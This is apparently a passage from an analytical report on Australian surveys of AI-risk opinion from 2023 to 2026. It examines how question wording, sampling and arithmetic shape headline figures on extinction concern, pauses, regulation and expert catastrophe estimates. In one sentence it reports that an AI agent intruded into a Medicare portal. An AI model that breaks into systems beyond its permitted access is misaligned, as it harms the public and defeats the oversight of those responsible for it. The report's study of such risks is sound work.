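Rethink Priorities found 59% agreement among US adults in June 2023, 11 points below the result for voters a month later. The Australian figure might have differed by a similar amount with another pollster and sample.

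### Fourteen possible harms

The team asked people how concerned they were about fourteen bad outcomes AI might cause. Respondents were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Other major concerns were AI replacing human jobs, helping with cyberattacks, operating lethal autonomous weapons and malfunctioning in critical infrastructure. Respondents were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and about bias and discrimination in AI decisions.

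Noetel and colleagues concluded that the media and the government focus on different risks from the ones Australians find most important. They contrasted the survey with the government's 2023 consultation on AI, which drew more than 500 submissions. Submitters wrote about biased decisions, misinformation that erodes trust in democratic institutions, and inequality caused by unemployment. Because submitters are often professionals with a particular field to defend, it isn't surprising that their concerns differ from the general public's, and this is a good reason to run a survey as well as a consultation.

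But the way the team described the harms probably affected their order. The top item combines three faults, so someone who worries about only one of them, such as untrustworthy chatbots, can rate the whole item highly. Bias in AI decisions is a more specific fault that also fits within the top item, because a recruitment system that rejects women is untrustworthy and offends most people's values. Some respondents who care about discrimination may have expressed that concern by rating the top item highly. The low position of bias also doesn't show that Australians are relaxed about it, because a harm can come last of fourteen and still worry most people.

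Losing work to AI was among respondents' greatest concerns, and reducing job losses was one of the more popular priorities for government. One reader of the results was surprised that present-day harms, including job losses, seemed to trouble people much less than catastrophe, but the survey doesn't support that reading for jobs. The comparison is also difficult because cyberattacks and infrastructure failures are hard to class as either present-day or catastrophic. A cyberattack might shut down one company's website or a whole city's water supply, and respondents had to decide for themselves how serious an attack to imagine.

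### First among AI priorities

Respondents next chose the top three AI priorities for the Australian government from a list. More people picked "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" than anything else. At least one in four chose each of the following:

- requiring audits to make sure that AI models are safe before release
- making AI companies liable for harms
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
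- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure people know when AI has produced what they are reading or watching

Every option was about AI, so the top-ranked option came first only among things the government might do about AI. The researchers wrote in their summary that it was the top priority for the government "in AI", but in the article Noetel and colleagues called it "the number one priority for government action", which a reader could easily take to mean all government action.

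An option can also rank first without a majority choosing it. Each person picks three options, so the shares add up to 300%. With twelve options, for example, each would get 25% if people chose at random, and one could come first with 35%. CommsRoom's *Calls grow for AI safety institute as Australians express concerns* reports that "most respondents" chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, but Noetel and colleagues reported only that it ranked first. The CommsRoom article quotes a spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group, and shares a passage with a press release distributed by Medianet (2024). Within months of the survey, campaigners were evidently using it to argue for an AI Safety Institute, which Australia did not yet have.

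Two options on the list also overlapped, since human extinction would be a catastrophic outcome. Respondents had three choices, so someone very worried about AI could pick both and add safety audits. Someone who saw extinction as an extreme kind of catastrophe might pick only the broader option and use the other two choices for jobs and liability. The overlap therefore probably reduced support for the extinction option more than for the broader one.

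It also makes the total number of people worried about severe harm hard to work out. Suppose 40% picked the broader option and 27% picked extinction. The share who picked at least one could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who picked extinction also picked the broader option, to 67%, if nobody picked both. An analyst would need to count how many people picked both to narrow the range.

The wording gave the winning option two further advantages. "Dangerous" outcomes include a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, so the option could attract people who aren't concerned about catastrophe. The option is also an aim, while audits and liability are means, and people who disagree about whether audits work can still agree on preventing danger. A list of only policies or only harms to prevent would have allowed a fairer comparison.

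The researchers also wrote that Australians would prefer the government preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes over "bringing the benefits of AI to everyone". If this comes from the same list, it means that more people picked the first option than the second. Respondents didn't have to choose between them, and some may have picked both.

The ranking is still a reasonable guide to which AI problems the public would like the government to work on, given its limited staff and time for AI policy. At least one in four people used one of their three choices on human extinction, even though the list also included jobs, liability and a less extreme version of the same concern. This is stronger evidence of concern than agreement with a statement, because choosing one policy left fewer choices for the others.

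### A regulator, a pause and a leading role abroad

Support for a new AI regulator was 86%, even higher than agreement with the extinction statement. The team compared the proposed body to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which makes the question easier to understand but also ties an unfamiliar proposal to an organisation people already know. Respondents also gave up nothing by approving. The 86% is therefore good evidence that Australians support a regulator in principle, but weaker evidence that they would accept higher prices or a long wait for new products.

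About two-thirds of respondents would have supported a six-month pause in AI development, which Noetel and colleagues described as time for regulators to catch up. If respondents read that reason without a counterargument, such as the risk of falling behind other countries, the wording probably raised support. American polls in 2023 found 51% to 61% in favour of a pause, so the Australian result isn't unusual.

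Many people who don't oppose AI also support a six-month pause in its development. Three in ten respondents opposed developing AI. Even if all of them backed the pause, they would make up less than half of its supporters. The rest, at least roughly a third of all respondents, either favoured developing AI or had no firm view. Supporting a pause is compatible with favouring AI, since people can want the technology developed and also want it checked before it is used.

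The published figures conflict on support for a third proposal, that Australia should lead international work on AI. The researchers reported in their summary that eight in ten wanted Australia to lead the international development and governance of AI, but wrote in the article that "nine in ten" wanted a leading role in international efforts to regulate AI development. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, from the advocacy organisation Good Ancestors, gives 94% for Australia leading on governance, with no source note beside the figure.

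A result close to 85% could explain the first two figures, since one writer might round it down and another up, but it can't explain 94%. The descriptions also differ. Someone who wants Australian companies to build more AI could agree that the country should lead its "development" without wanting to regulate it. "About eight in ten" is the safest version to quote. Even that figure may reflect national pride as much as views on AI, because people like the idea of their own country leading the world and the question mentioned no trade-offs.

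Noetel and colleagues ended their article with seven recommendations. Three of them (a dedicated regulator, independent audits and liability for companies) match measures that respondents supported or often chose. The others include a laboratory able to audit the most advanced systems and more public money for AI safety research. A voter could support a regulator but object to paying for a laboratory, so the survey's support for a regulator can't be counted as support for the laboratory. The researchers also criticised the voluntary standards in the government's January 2024 interim response. The 86% support for a medicines-style regulator is more relevant to that criticism, because such a regulator's rules would not be voluntary.

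### How likely people think extinction is

Asked about possible causes of human extinction, respondents judged AI the third most likely, after nuclear war and climate change. They ranked it above an asteroid impact and, four years after COVID-19 reached Australia, above a pandemic. This ranking is useful support for the 80% figure because respondents had to compare risks rather than agree with a statement.

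Respondents were comparing causes that the researchers had named, however, and a person can rank AI above pandemics without having thought much about either that year. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people to name risks in their own words, only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities. Australians might have mentioned it more or less often.

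About one in three Australians thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the same 50-year period, and 22% gave an answer that high. A Roy Morgan poll of Australians in August 2023 found that 20% believed AI presents a risk of extinction within 20 years.

The Roy Morgan figure is lower, even though its respondents only had to accept that there was *a risk*, which is a much weaker claim than that extinction is moderately likely. The shorter period in Roy Morgan's question probably explains part of the gap. Some people may also answer a yes-or-no question about "a risk" as if it meant a serious one. The polling methods differed too, since Roy Morgan polled by text message and the Queensland team used an opt-in panel. Between a fifth and a third of Australians seem to have taken the possibility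 seriously in 2023 and early 2024, but the surveys don't support a more exact figure.

Combining the likelihood question with the extinction statement shows something that neither does alone. If 80% agreed with the statement and about 33% thought extinction at least moderately likely, then at least 47% must have agreed without thinking it even moderately likely:

80% − 33% = 47%

Nearly half of Australians wanted the world to prioritise preventing something they considered fairly unlikely, or whose likelihood they couldn't judge. This is sensible when the harm would be so large, but it means the 80% isn't the share of Australians who expect AI to kill everyone. The share who thought that moderately likely was less than half as large.

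### Whether the survey exaggerated people's concern

When the team posted its results online, a reader raised a "mild" worry that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. The reader thought the public's answers looked surprisingly like the views of specialists in existential risk. If people who know little about the subject give the same answers as the specialists, the specialists' questions may have produced those answers.

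Noetel replied that he wasn't very surprised. He said that surveys of the public in an earlier forecasting tournament on existential risk had also produced fairly high estimates, around 5% for AI. He added that most people, himself included, are bad at telling apart probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The reader answered that SARA's results seemed to imply a chance higher than 5%.

They need not. If a third of people put the chance of extinction at 15% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would be 5%:

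(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × 0%) = 5%

Noetel's second point is a problem for his own survey, though. If people can't distinguish one chance in ten from one in a hundred thousand, then respondents who chose "moderately likely" were expressing a feeling that extinction is a real possibility, which isn't much of a forecast. That feeling is still worth knowing about, but the one-in-three result doesn't measure the same thing as an expert's probability.

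The other answers are some evidence against that suspicion. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI would do more good or harm, and more supported its development than opposed it. Two-thirds didn't think extinction was even moderately likely. If the questionnaire had simply frightened people, their answers would probably have been gloomier throughout, unless the general questions came before the alarming ones. The answers also match expert opinion only partly, since job replacement was among the public's top concerns but isn't usually what specialists in existential risk worry about most.

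Noetel offered a tentative explanation for why people support AI and also want strict controls on it. He suggested that people like technology, but when asked what the government should do, they want it to keep them safe. He compared this to Australians who support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons.

This is plausible and makes the answers consistent with each other, but it also makes them weaker evidence about AI in particular. If people want the government to protect them from whatever danger a pollster describes, a survey about food poisoning or bushfires might find equally large majorities for action. To show that people care more about AI than about those dangers, the team would have had to ask about all of them together.

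Surveys on other subjects allow only a guess at how far the 80% might fall under a tougher design. In the 2022 comparison of Australian survey methods, the worst opt-in panel missed the benchmark on multiculturalism by 14 points. An error of that size would bring 80% down to 66%. In the American experiment on military strength, agreement was 22 points lower when respondents could choose an alternative, and a similar drop would leave 58%. Either drop alone would leave a majority, but both together at full size would leave 44%. It is reasonable to believe that most Australians in early 2024 thought the world should take extinction risk from AI seriously, but less reasonable to conclude that 80% did.

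Noetel himself raised the most damaging objection. He said he didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the survey had made trade-offs clearer, for example by telling them what they would lose under a policy that put risks first, and he asked readers how to do it better. Respondents in 2024 could back the pause and the regulator without giving up a cheaper medical scan or a pay rise. Noetel and his team included some of those losses in the questions for the 2025 survey.

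## The 2025 survey on acceptable risk and delay

For the second SARA survey, the Queensland researchers wrote trade-off questions, in which respondents can have more of one good thing only by giving up some of another. They asked 933 Australians these and other questions in 2025. Noetel's January 2026 article announcing the results gives the sample size but not the fieldwork dates, how the team recruited respondents or who funded the survey. A random sample of 933 people has a margin of error of up to 3.2 percentage points.

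In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Michael Noetel*, Noetel writes that he chairs Effective Altruism Australia and considers AI the most likely existential risk of the coming century. His article also argues for specific laws. Readers therefore have good reason to look closely at the options in each question.

The table sets the published results beside their nearest equivalents from 2024.

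| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down | About two-thirds would support a six-month pause | 80% would support a ten-year delay that cuts catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% |
| Regulation | 86% want a new body to regulate AI | 74% worry about too little regulation, 26% about too much |
| What government should do about AI | "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" came first on a list | 72% put managing risks before driving innovation |
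| Benefits and harms | Four in ten expect more good, four in ten more harm | Half would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for very large benefits |
| Extinction statement | 80% agree | No result in Noetel's article |

The questions in each pair differ, so comparing them can't show whether opinion changed between the surveys. The extinction statement and the ten-year delay both have figures of 80% only by coincidence.

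### Ten years or fifty

In the delay question, people compare two futures. In one, companies keep developing advanced AI and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. In the other, advanced AI arrives ten years later and the risk is 0.5%. Anyone who prefers the second future values a 4.5-percentage-point cut in risk more than having advanced AI ten years sooner. Researchers can lengthen the delay to see when people stop accepting it.

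Noetel reports that a majority would accept a 50-year delay but gives no exact figure, so support may have fallen by almost 30 points between the 10-year and 50-year delays, or hardly at all. A large fall would suggest that people weighed the length of the delay. A small one could mean either that they care a great deal about the risk or that they paid little attention to the number of years.

More people supported the ten-year delay than had supported a six-month pause the year before, although ten years is twenty times as long. The most likely reason is that the delay in the 2025 question came with a tenfold cut in risk, while the pause in the 2024 question came with no specified result. People seem to care more about safety than about the length of the delay.

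How good the bargain is depends on what a catastrophe would do. Noetel mentions biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats nobody has considered yet, but he doesn't give a number of deaths or say by what year the 5% applies. Multiplying the cut in risk by the death toll gives the average number of lives saved:

4.5% × 1 million deaths = 45,000

4.5% × 8 billion deaths = 360 million

A reasonable person might think a ten-year wait is too long for the first result but easily worthwhile for the second. Respondents who gave the same answer may have had very different disasters in mind.

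The published wording is also vague about what people would give up by accepting a delay. They would keep the chatbots they already use but go without future inventions, such as a cancer drug that AI might help discover, and the wording includes no such examples. A 50-year delay is a more serious sacrifice, because a 40-year-old who accepts it will be 90 before advanced AI arrives.

For people who dislike AI, however, even fifty years costs nothing. In 2024 only four in ten Australians supported developing AI. If that was still true in 2025, and if everyone else accepted the ten-year delay, AI's supporters must have supplied the rest:

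80% − 60% = 20%

At least half of AI's supporters would then have agreed to wait ten years for something they wanted, which is better evidence of concern than anything in the 2024 survey. The 50-year result doesn't support the same conclusion, because the entire majority could be people who didn't support AI.

### Longer life at a 1% risk

In another question, half of the respondents said they would refuse AI that would solve climate change and extend lifespans by 20 years but carry a 1% risk of catastrophe.

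For someone who thinks only of their own survival, this is an excellent offer. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and suppose the catastrophe would kill her at once. If she accepts, she has a 99% chance of living 60 years:

99% × 60 years = 59.4 years

On average she gains more than 19 years, and she would still gain at any risk below one in three, since two-thirds of 60 years is 40 years.

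People who refuse must therefore have other reasons. Some may feel that nobody has the right to gamble with the lives of people who were never asked, such as children or people in other countries. Others may not believe that AI could deliver the benefits, so they see only a risk. And some may have read "1%" simply as "some risk of catastrophe" and rejected it. A larger benefit might never overcome the first group's moral objection, but the second group might change their minds if AI produced a working cure for a major disease.

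The answers to this trade-off are the hardest of those published to dismiss as given lightly, because respondents had to turn down a large personal benefit. Respondents were also more divided on it than on any of the others.

### Whether people distinguish 5% from 0.5%

The risks in the 2025 trade-offs were 5%, 1% and 0.5%, all in a range where, by Noetel's own account, most people are bad at telling probabilities apart.

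The researchers could test whether the size of the reduction matters by telling a random half of the sample that the delay cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half that it cuts the risk from 5% to 4%. If equal shares accepted the delay, people would be responding to the promise of less risk, regardless of how much less. Noetel's article includes no such comparison, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much Australians value a 4.5-point reduction in risk.

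Survey evidence from the United States also suggests that people notice lengths of time. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within 10 years and within 50, they gave clearly different answers. However, the same people answered both questions, which made the difference between the periods hard to miss.

Asking people to give a probability on a slider creates a different problem, because small probabilities are hard to tell apart. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes an October 2023 survey in which American voters and AI experts rated the likelihood of 18 risks on a slider from 0% to 100%, with a marker at every 20%. On a slider ten centimetres long, 5% is five millimetres from the zero end and 0.5% is half a millimetre from it. A researcher can't tell a considered answer of 0.5% from a slightly clumsy attempt at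 2%, whether it came from a voter or an expert.

The Queensland team avoided that problem by stating the probabilities, but respondents then had to work out what 0.5% means. "5 in 1,000 instead of 50 in 1,000" would probably have been easier to picture. The American researchers also asked a question without probabilities, in which people chose whether to pause AI development, slow it, keep its current pace or accelerate it. That question can't measure how much risk people would accept, but it lets those who are content with the current pace say so.

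### Risk management or innovation

In the 2025 survey, 72% of respondents said the government should put managing AI's risks ahead of driving innovation. Most (74%) were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while 26% were more worried that it would regulate too much. Both questions required a choice between two options, so these results are more reliable than the 2024 finding that 86% approved of a new regulator.

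The 74% and 26% add up to 100%, so the percentages leave no room for people who thought the government would get it about right or who had no opinion. Even so, if as many as 30% of the sample had no real view and split evenly, 59% of the whole sample would still have had a genuine worry about too little regulation, against 11% for too much:

74% − 15% = 59%

26% − 15% = 11%

Noetel reports that 83% believe regulation already lags behind the technology. Since this group and the 26% who see too much regulation as the greater danger add up to 109%, at least 9% of respondents must hold both views. The views are compatible, since a small business owner can think the law is out of date and still worry about what parliament will replace it with.

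The 72% result is about as close as the survey comes to the question of government priorities, and it concerns only priorities within AI policy. Fewer people might have chosen risk management if the alternative had been new jobs in their own town instead of something as abstract as "innovation".

### Trust in technology companies

Only 23% of respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When the researchers asked what stops people from using AI, the most common answer was privacy (57%), followed by "I don't trust the companies making AI" (32%). Lack of knowledge ranked lower. About nine in ten said they would trust AI more if Australia had safeguards such as mandatory safety tests for frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

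Noetel concludes that a lack of trust, not over-regulation, is holding back the use of AI. He directs the argument at the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which wants AI-specific regulation to be a last resort. The low trust in companies supports his argument, because leaving safety to them means relying on people few Australians trust to provide it.

The list of barriers supports him less well. Privacy was the most common barrier, cited by well over half of respondents, while fewer than a third cited distrust of AI companies. Privacy law is one of the existing frameworks that the Commission would rather use, and worries about privacy might call for strengthening it rather than passing a law specific to AI.

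The nine in ten who said safeguards would increase their trust also gave up nothing by saying so. It is hard to imagine anyone trusting an AI model less because an independent auditor had checked it. More trust would not necessarily lead them to use AI more. Better evidence on that would come from what people do after a country introduces such rules.

### The claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

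The survey's most quoted result combines public opinion with expert forecasts. According to Noetel, 94% of Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher based on experts' estimates, and 30,000 times higher based on those of AI specialists. He compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

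He doesn't show the calculation in the article, but most of it can be worked out from the figures he gives. For aviation he uses a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. These agree with each other if passengers around the world take 4.5 billion flights a year:

150 × 30 million = 4.5 billion

A risk 4,000 times higher would mean 600,000 deaths a year, and this fits the image of the Dreamliners if each has about 330 people on board:

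4,000 × 150 = 600,000

5 crashes × 365 days × 330 people = 602,250

On the AI side, Noetel cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. He adds that AI researchers and company heads give 2% to 25%. To turn a 2% chance into deaths per year, one has to spread it over the roughly 75 years to 2100 and assume a death toll. Working backwards from 600,000 deaths a year gives the toll that the claim requires:

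600,000 × 75 ÷ 2% = 2.25 billion

The same calculation for the higher ratio, with a 12% chance, gives 2.8 billion deaths. Both ratios therefore make sense if the average catastrophe kills between two and three billion people. That average could arise if, for example, the 2% consists of a 0.4% chance that everyone dies and a 1.6% chance that a tenth of humanity does.

Noetel may have used a different method, because another calculation also gives 4,000. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 2% risk by 2100 is about 1 in 3,750 per year for each person. Someone who takes one return flight a year has a 1-in-15-million risk of dying in a crash, and 15 million divided by 3,750 is 4,000. The table shows how much the result depends on the units, assuming a 2% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people.

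| Risk of dying in a plane crash | Risk of dying in an AI catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One flight: 1 in 30 million | By 2100: 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| One flight: 1 in 30 million | One year: 1 in 3,750 | 8,000 |
| One year, with one return flight: 1 in 15 million | One year: 1 in 3,750 | 4,000 |
| One year, average person: 1 in 53 million | One year: 1 in 3,750 | 14,000 |
| By 2100, average person: 1 in 710,000 | By 2100: 1 in 50 | 14,000 |

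The first two ratios are misleading because they compare a single flight with a year or a lifetime. The last two are the same because both sides of each comparison cover the same period. For a whole population, the fairest version is:

ratio = chance of catastrophe × deaths ÷ 75 years ÷ 150 deaths a year

The ratio this formula gives depends most on the death toll. With a 2% chance of catastrophe, the ratio is about 14,000 if everyone dies, about 1,400 if a tenth of humanity dies, and less than 2 if a million people die. A ratio of less than 2 would make AI roughly as dangerous as flying.

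The aviation figure can also vary. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an article about what AI developers could learn from airlines, puts the risk to a passenger on an American airline below 1 in 98 million. That standard is more than three times as strict as Noetel's and would raise the 4,000 figure to about 13,000.

Measuring safety per use, as aviation does per flight, would lower it. If a billion people each used AI once a day, a standard of one death per 30 million uses would allow about 12,000 deaths a year, so 600,000 deaths would be about 50 times too many. But a per-use standard suits risks that people choose to take, such as flying, and a virus designed with AI could kill people who had never used a computer.

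It is also doubtful that 94% of Australians hold AI to a standard of 1 in 30 million. Noetel doesn't say whether respondents saw that number. Many probably took "as safe as commercial aviation" to mean "very safe", and some may have been thinking of a driverless car or a medical chatbot, which are much more natural to compare with a flight.

The survey's own answers point the same way. Half of the respondents would refuse the 1% risk that came with longer lives. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both asked for aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% risk:

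94% + 50% − 100% = 44%

A 1% risk is 300,000 times as large as 1 in 30 million, so for these people the aviation standard is closer to a default than a fixed limit. They would relax it for a large enough benefit, as many patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation.

The forecasts are the weakest input. A forecaster can build a good record on elections and wars, because those questions are settled within months or years, but nobody has a record on what happens by 2100. Noetel also describes the result as the risk that Australians "currently face", which treats the danger as equal in every year to the end of the century. Today's risk is lower than the average if most of the danger lies decades ahead, and higher if it is concentrated in the next few years.

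The figure of "4,000 times" is too exact given all these assumptions, but the general point doesn't depend on most of them. Even the lowest forecast implies that AI is hundreds or thousands of times more dangerous than flying, if a catastrophe means hundreds of millions of deaths.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Some of the same researchers have since collected estimates from 272 experts from many countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. According to Noetel's summary (2026), the team ran three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of AI risk.

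Unlike the survey article, this study defines catastrophe. UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports the definition as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With what the researchers call pragmatic mitigations, the number falls to five. The experts' top priorities were AI cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressure among developers and failures of governance.

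At first sight these estimates are far more alarming than the forecasts behind the 4,000, which gave 2% to 12% for the whole period to 2100. If a 10% chance every five years continued for 75 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%

The two groups can't be forecasting the same thing. A cyberattack that cost banks US$100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, but it would add nothing to a comparison with deaths in plane crashes. Even if every catastrophe in the study killed exactly a million people, a 10% chance over five years would come to 20,000 deaths a year, or about 130 times the toll from aviation:

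10% × 1 million ÷ 5 ÷ 150 = 133

Neil Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. He repeated the aviation comparison, saying that people would treat risks at that level as intolerable in aviation or nuclear power. On deaths alone, the study supports a multiple much smaller than 4,000, although a million deaths is only the minimum and some of the disasters the experts had in mind would presumably be much worse.

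The experts' averages also need care because MIT presents mean probabilities for the scenario with mitigations, and a few very high answers can pull up a mean. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is 10.8%, although nine of the ten think the risk is small. People who choose to specialise in AI risk are also more likely than other AI researchers to think it serious. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with famous colleagues, but the group of experts still leaves out people who never thought the subject worth studying.

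The study is more useful for judging the delay question. Respondents in 2025 had to assume that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. The experts also thought action could greatly reduce the danger, but they were judging practical safety measures, which a government could adopt without stopping development. If such measures achieved most of the reduction, a long delay would not be worthwhile even for very cautious people.

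A delay would also be hard to arrange. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech told UQ News that competition leaves AI companies and governments with little incentive to slow down, and that treaties and other collective measures may become necessary. The Australian government could ask other countries to support the ten-year delay that 80% of respondents said they would support, but it couldn't bring one about alone. The companies building the most advanced models are mainly American and Chinese, so stopping AI development within Australia would leave the global risk almost unchanged.

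## Repeated and international surveys: whether concern has grown and how Australia compares

The two SARA surveys can't show whether Australians became more worried about AI, because the researchers changed their questions between 2024 and 2025. The Lowy Institute, Roy Morgan and Talbot Mills Research have each repeated some questions, so their results are the best evidence on whether concern has grown.

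Comparing answers to different questions can suggest changes in opinion that never happened. In January 2026 a Talbot Mills survey found that 46% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In March the Lowy Institute found 64%. The 18-point difference is more likely to come from the different answer options the pollsters offered than from a change in opinion over about six weeks.

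Every poll has some error from its wording and its sample, and these errors cancel out only if they stay the same:

measured change = true change + (error in second poll − error in first poll)

Repeated polls can measure change accurately even if their sample is biased, as long as the bias stays the same, but improving the sample between polls can distort the trend. Suppose a panel overstates worry by five points, and true worry rises from 47% to 59%. Two polls of that panel will show 52% and 64%, which are both too high but give the correct rise of 12 points. If the pollster switches to a perfect sample for the second poll, the results will be 52% and 59%, and the rise will look like seven points.

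### The Lowy Institute's series

The Lowy Institute told respondents that the use of AI is becoming increasingly widespread, then asked whether its potential benefits to society or its potential risks were greater. Neelam's *Artificial intelligence* reported the first results, from 2024, when 52% said the risks were greater and 45% said the benefits were. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the March 2026 figures at 64% and 34%. In November, Xinhua reported a third result, in which 65% said the risks were greater.

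The institute questioned 2,013 people in March 2026. Both results in a comparison have sampling error, so the margin for a change is larger than the margin for a single poll:

margin for a change = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the first poll's result and sample size, and p₂ and n₂ are the second's. Assuming 2,000 respondents in 2024, the margin for the rise from 52% to 64% is:

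1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 2,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 2,013) = 0.030, or 3.0 points

The March poll's design effect of 1.13 raises the margin of error on the 12-point increase to 3.2 points. The true increase was probably between 9 and 15 points, and is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The Social Research Centre recruited new panel members between the two polls, so the samples weren't identical, but that alone seems unlikely to have added 12 points after weighting for age, education, gender and location.

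The one-point rise from March to November, by contrast, is within the margin of error. With another 2,000 respondents in November, the margin on the change is 3.1 points, so worry could have fallen by about two points or risen by about four. Rounding could also exaggerate the change, since 64.4% and 64.6% would be reported as 64% and 65%.

Between those two readings, in September, Australians learned that an AI agent had intruded into a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The incident evidently didn't cause a large and lasting shift in answers to this question. It may still have alarmed people, because someone who already thought the risks were greater would give the same answer after becoming much more worried.

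Australians also grew gloomier about other subjects between 2024 and 2026. According to Lyons-Jones, 59% were pessimistic about the country's economic performance in March 2026, compared with 42% in 2024. The share who saw cultural diversity as positive fell from 90% to 73%. The 2026 fieldwork began two days after the United States and Israel announced strikes on Iran. Some people may have judged AI more harshly because they felt worse about the world. But not every worry grew, as the share who wanted immediate and costly action on global warming fell from 57% to 49%.

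### Roy Morgan's two polls

Roy Morgan asked about problems rather than risks. It asked half of the respondents whether they agreed that AI "creates more problems than it solves", and the other half whether they agreed with the reverse statement. People who agree with everything would push the two halves in opposite directions, so this design removes much of the agreement bias that affects single statements. The share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57% in August 2023 to 65% in October 2025.

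The company also asked both times, in the same words, whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. The share answering yes rose from 20% to 25%.

The samples differed in one known way. The 2023 poll questioned 1,481 people aged 16 and over, while the 2025 poll questioned 3,543 people aged 18 and over. People aged 16 and 17 are only about 3% of the older group. Even if none of them had thought in 2023 that AI creates more problems, leaving them out would have raised the result by less than two points:

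57% ÷ 97% = 58.8%

A larger uncertainty is who replied. People with strong views about AI may be more likely to open the link in a text-message poll, and nobody knows whether this was equally true in both years.

The Campaign for AI Safety took part in the first poll and had an interest in the answers. Its coordinator, Nik Samoylov, used them to argue that the government should regulate AI and ban the development of dangerous systems without delay. The repeat poll had no named partner and found more concern, so the campaign's involvement in the fieldwork probably didn't inflate the first result. But both polls used the same wording, so they share any bias in the questions.

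People who think AI creates more problems are also more likely to see an extinction risk. In 2023, 28% of them did, compared with 10% of everyone else. The growth of this group can explain only a small part of the rise in the extinction result. If both rates had stayed the same while the group grew from 57% to 65%, the result in 2025 would have been:

(65% × 28%) + (35% × 10%) = 21.7%

The actual figure was 25%, so belief in an extinction risk must also have spread within at least one of the two groups.

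People's stated reasons for disliking AI changed too. In 2023 the most common reason was job losses, followed by the need for regulation and the potential for misuse. In 2025 the leading reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%) and environmental harm (18%), with job losses fifth (14%). Roy Morgan may have grouped the comments differently in the two years, but many of the 2025 complaints sound like they came from people who had used AI tools or seen others use them. Extinction wasn't among the top five reasons, so the rise from 57% to 65% doesn't show that fear of catastrophe grew.

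### Half a year with little change

Talbot Mills Research asked similar samples of about 2,000 people the same questions in August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows its results alongside those of the other two series. The Lowy Institute's margins of error account for the design effect. The other margins are too small because they assume simple random sampling.

| Statement | Pollster or sponsor | Period | Result | Change | Margin |
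|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Lowy Institute | 2024 to March 2026 | 52% to 64% | +12 | 3.2 |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Xinhua, for the latest result | March to November 2026 | 64% to 65% | +1 | 3.1 |
| AI creates more problems than it solves | Roy Morgan | August 2023 to October 2025 | 57% to 65% | +8 | 3.0 |
| AI presents a risk of extinction within 20 years | Roy Morgan | August 2023 to October 2025 | 20% to 25% | +5 | 2.5 |
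| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Safe AI Campaign | August 2025 to January 2026 | 46% to 46% | 0 | 3.1 |
| AI is moving too fast | Safe AI Campaign | August 2025 to January 2026 | 64% to 63% | −1 | 3.0 |
| Concerned about job losses from AI | Safe AI Campaign | August 2025 to January 2026 | 83% to 77% | −6 | 2.5 |

The Safe AI Campaign tracked concern about fourteen harms over those months. Concern fell for twelve of them, mostly by amounts small enough to be chance, and rose only for AI's use of energy and water. When people named AI's biggest risk in their own words, the share who mentioned AI escaping human control, the tracked answer closest to catastrophic risk, went from 12% to 10%.

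The three series are consistent with worry rising between 2023 and mid-2025 and then levelling off. This timing is a guess, because no pollster asked the same question throughout the period. The evidence for the rise itself is stronger, because two pollsters found it using different questions and different kinds of sample.

### The extinction result beside SARA's

Roy Morgan's later figure of 25% is closer to SARA's one in three than its first figure was. But Roy Morgan and SARA asked about different periods and offered different answer options, so the gap between their results can't measure a trend.

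SARA's other extinction result helps to show what Roy Morgan's respondents meant by "a risk". In August 2023, 80% of them said AI presented no risk of extinction within two decades. Five months later, 80% of SARA respondents agreed with the extinction statement. If both results are right and few people changed their minds in between, at least 60% of Australians held both views:

80% + 80% − 100% = 60%

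Some respondents who answered "no" may have expected the danger to be more than 20 years away, and others probably meant that the risk was small. Roy Morgan's 25% is therefore better read as the share who see a serious danger fairly soon than as the share who think the chance is above zero.

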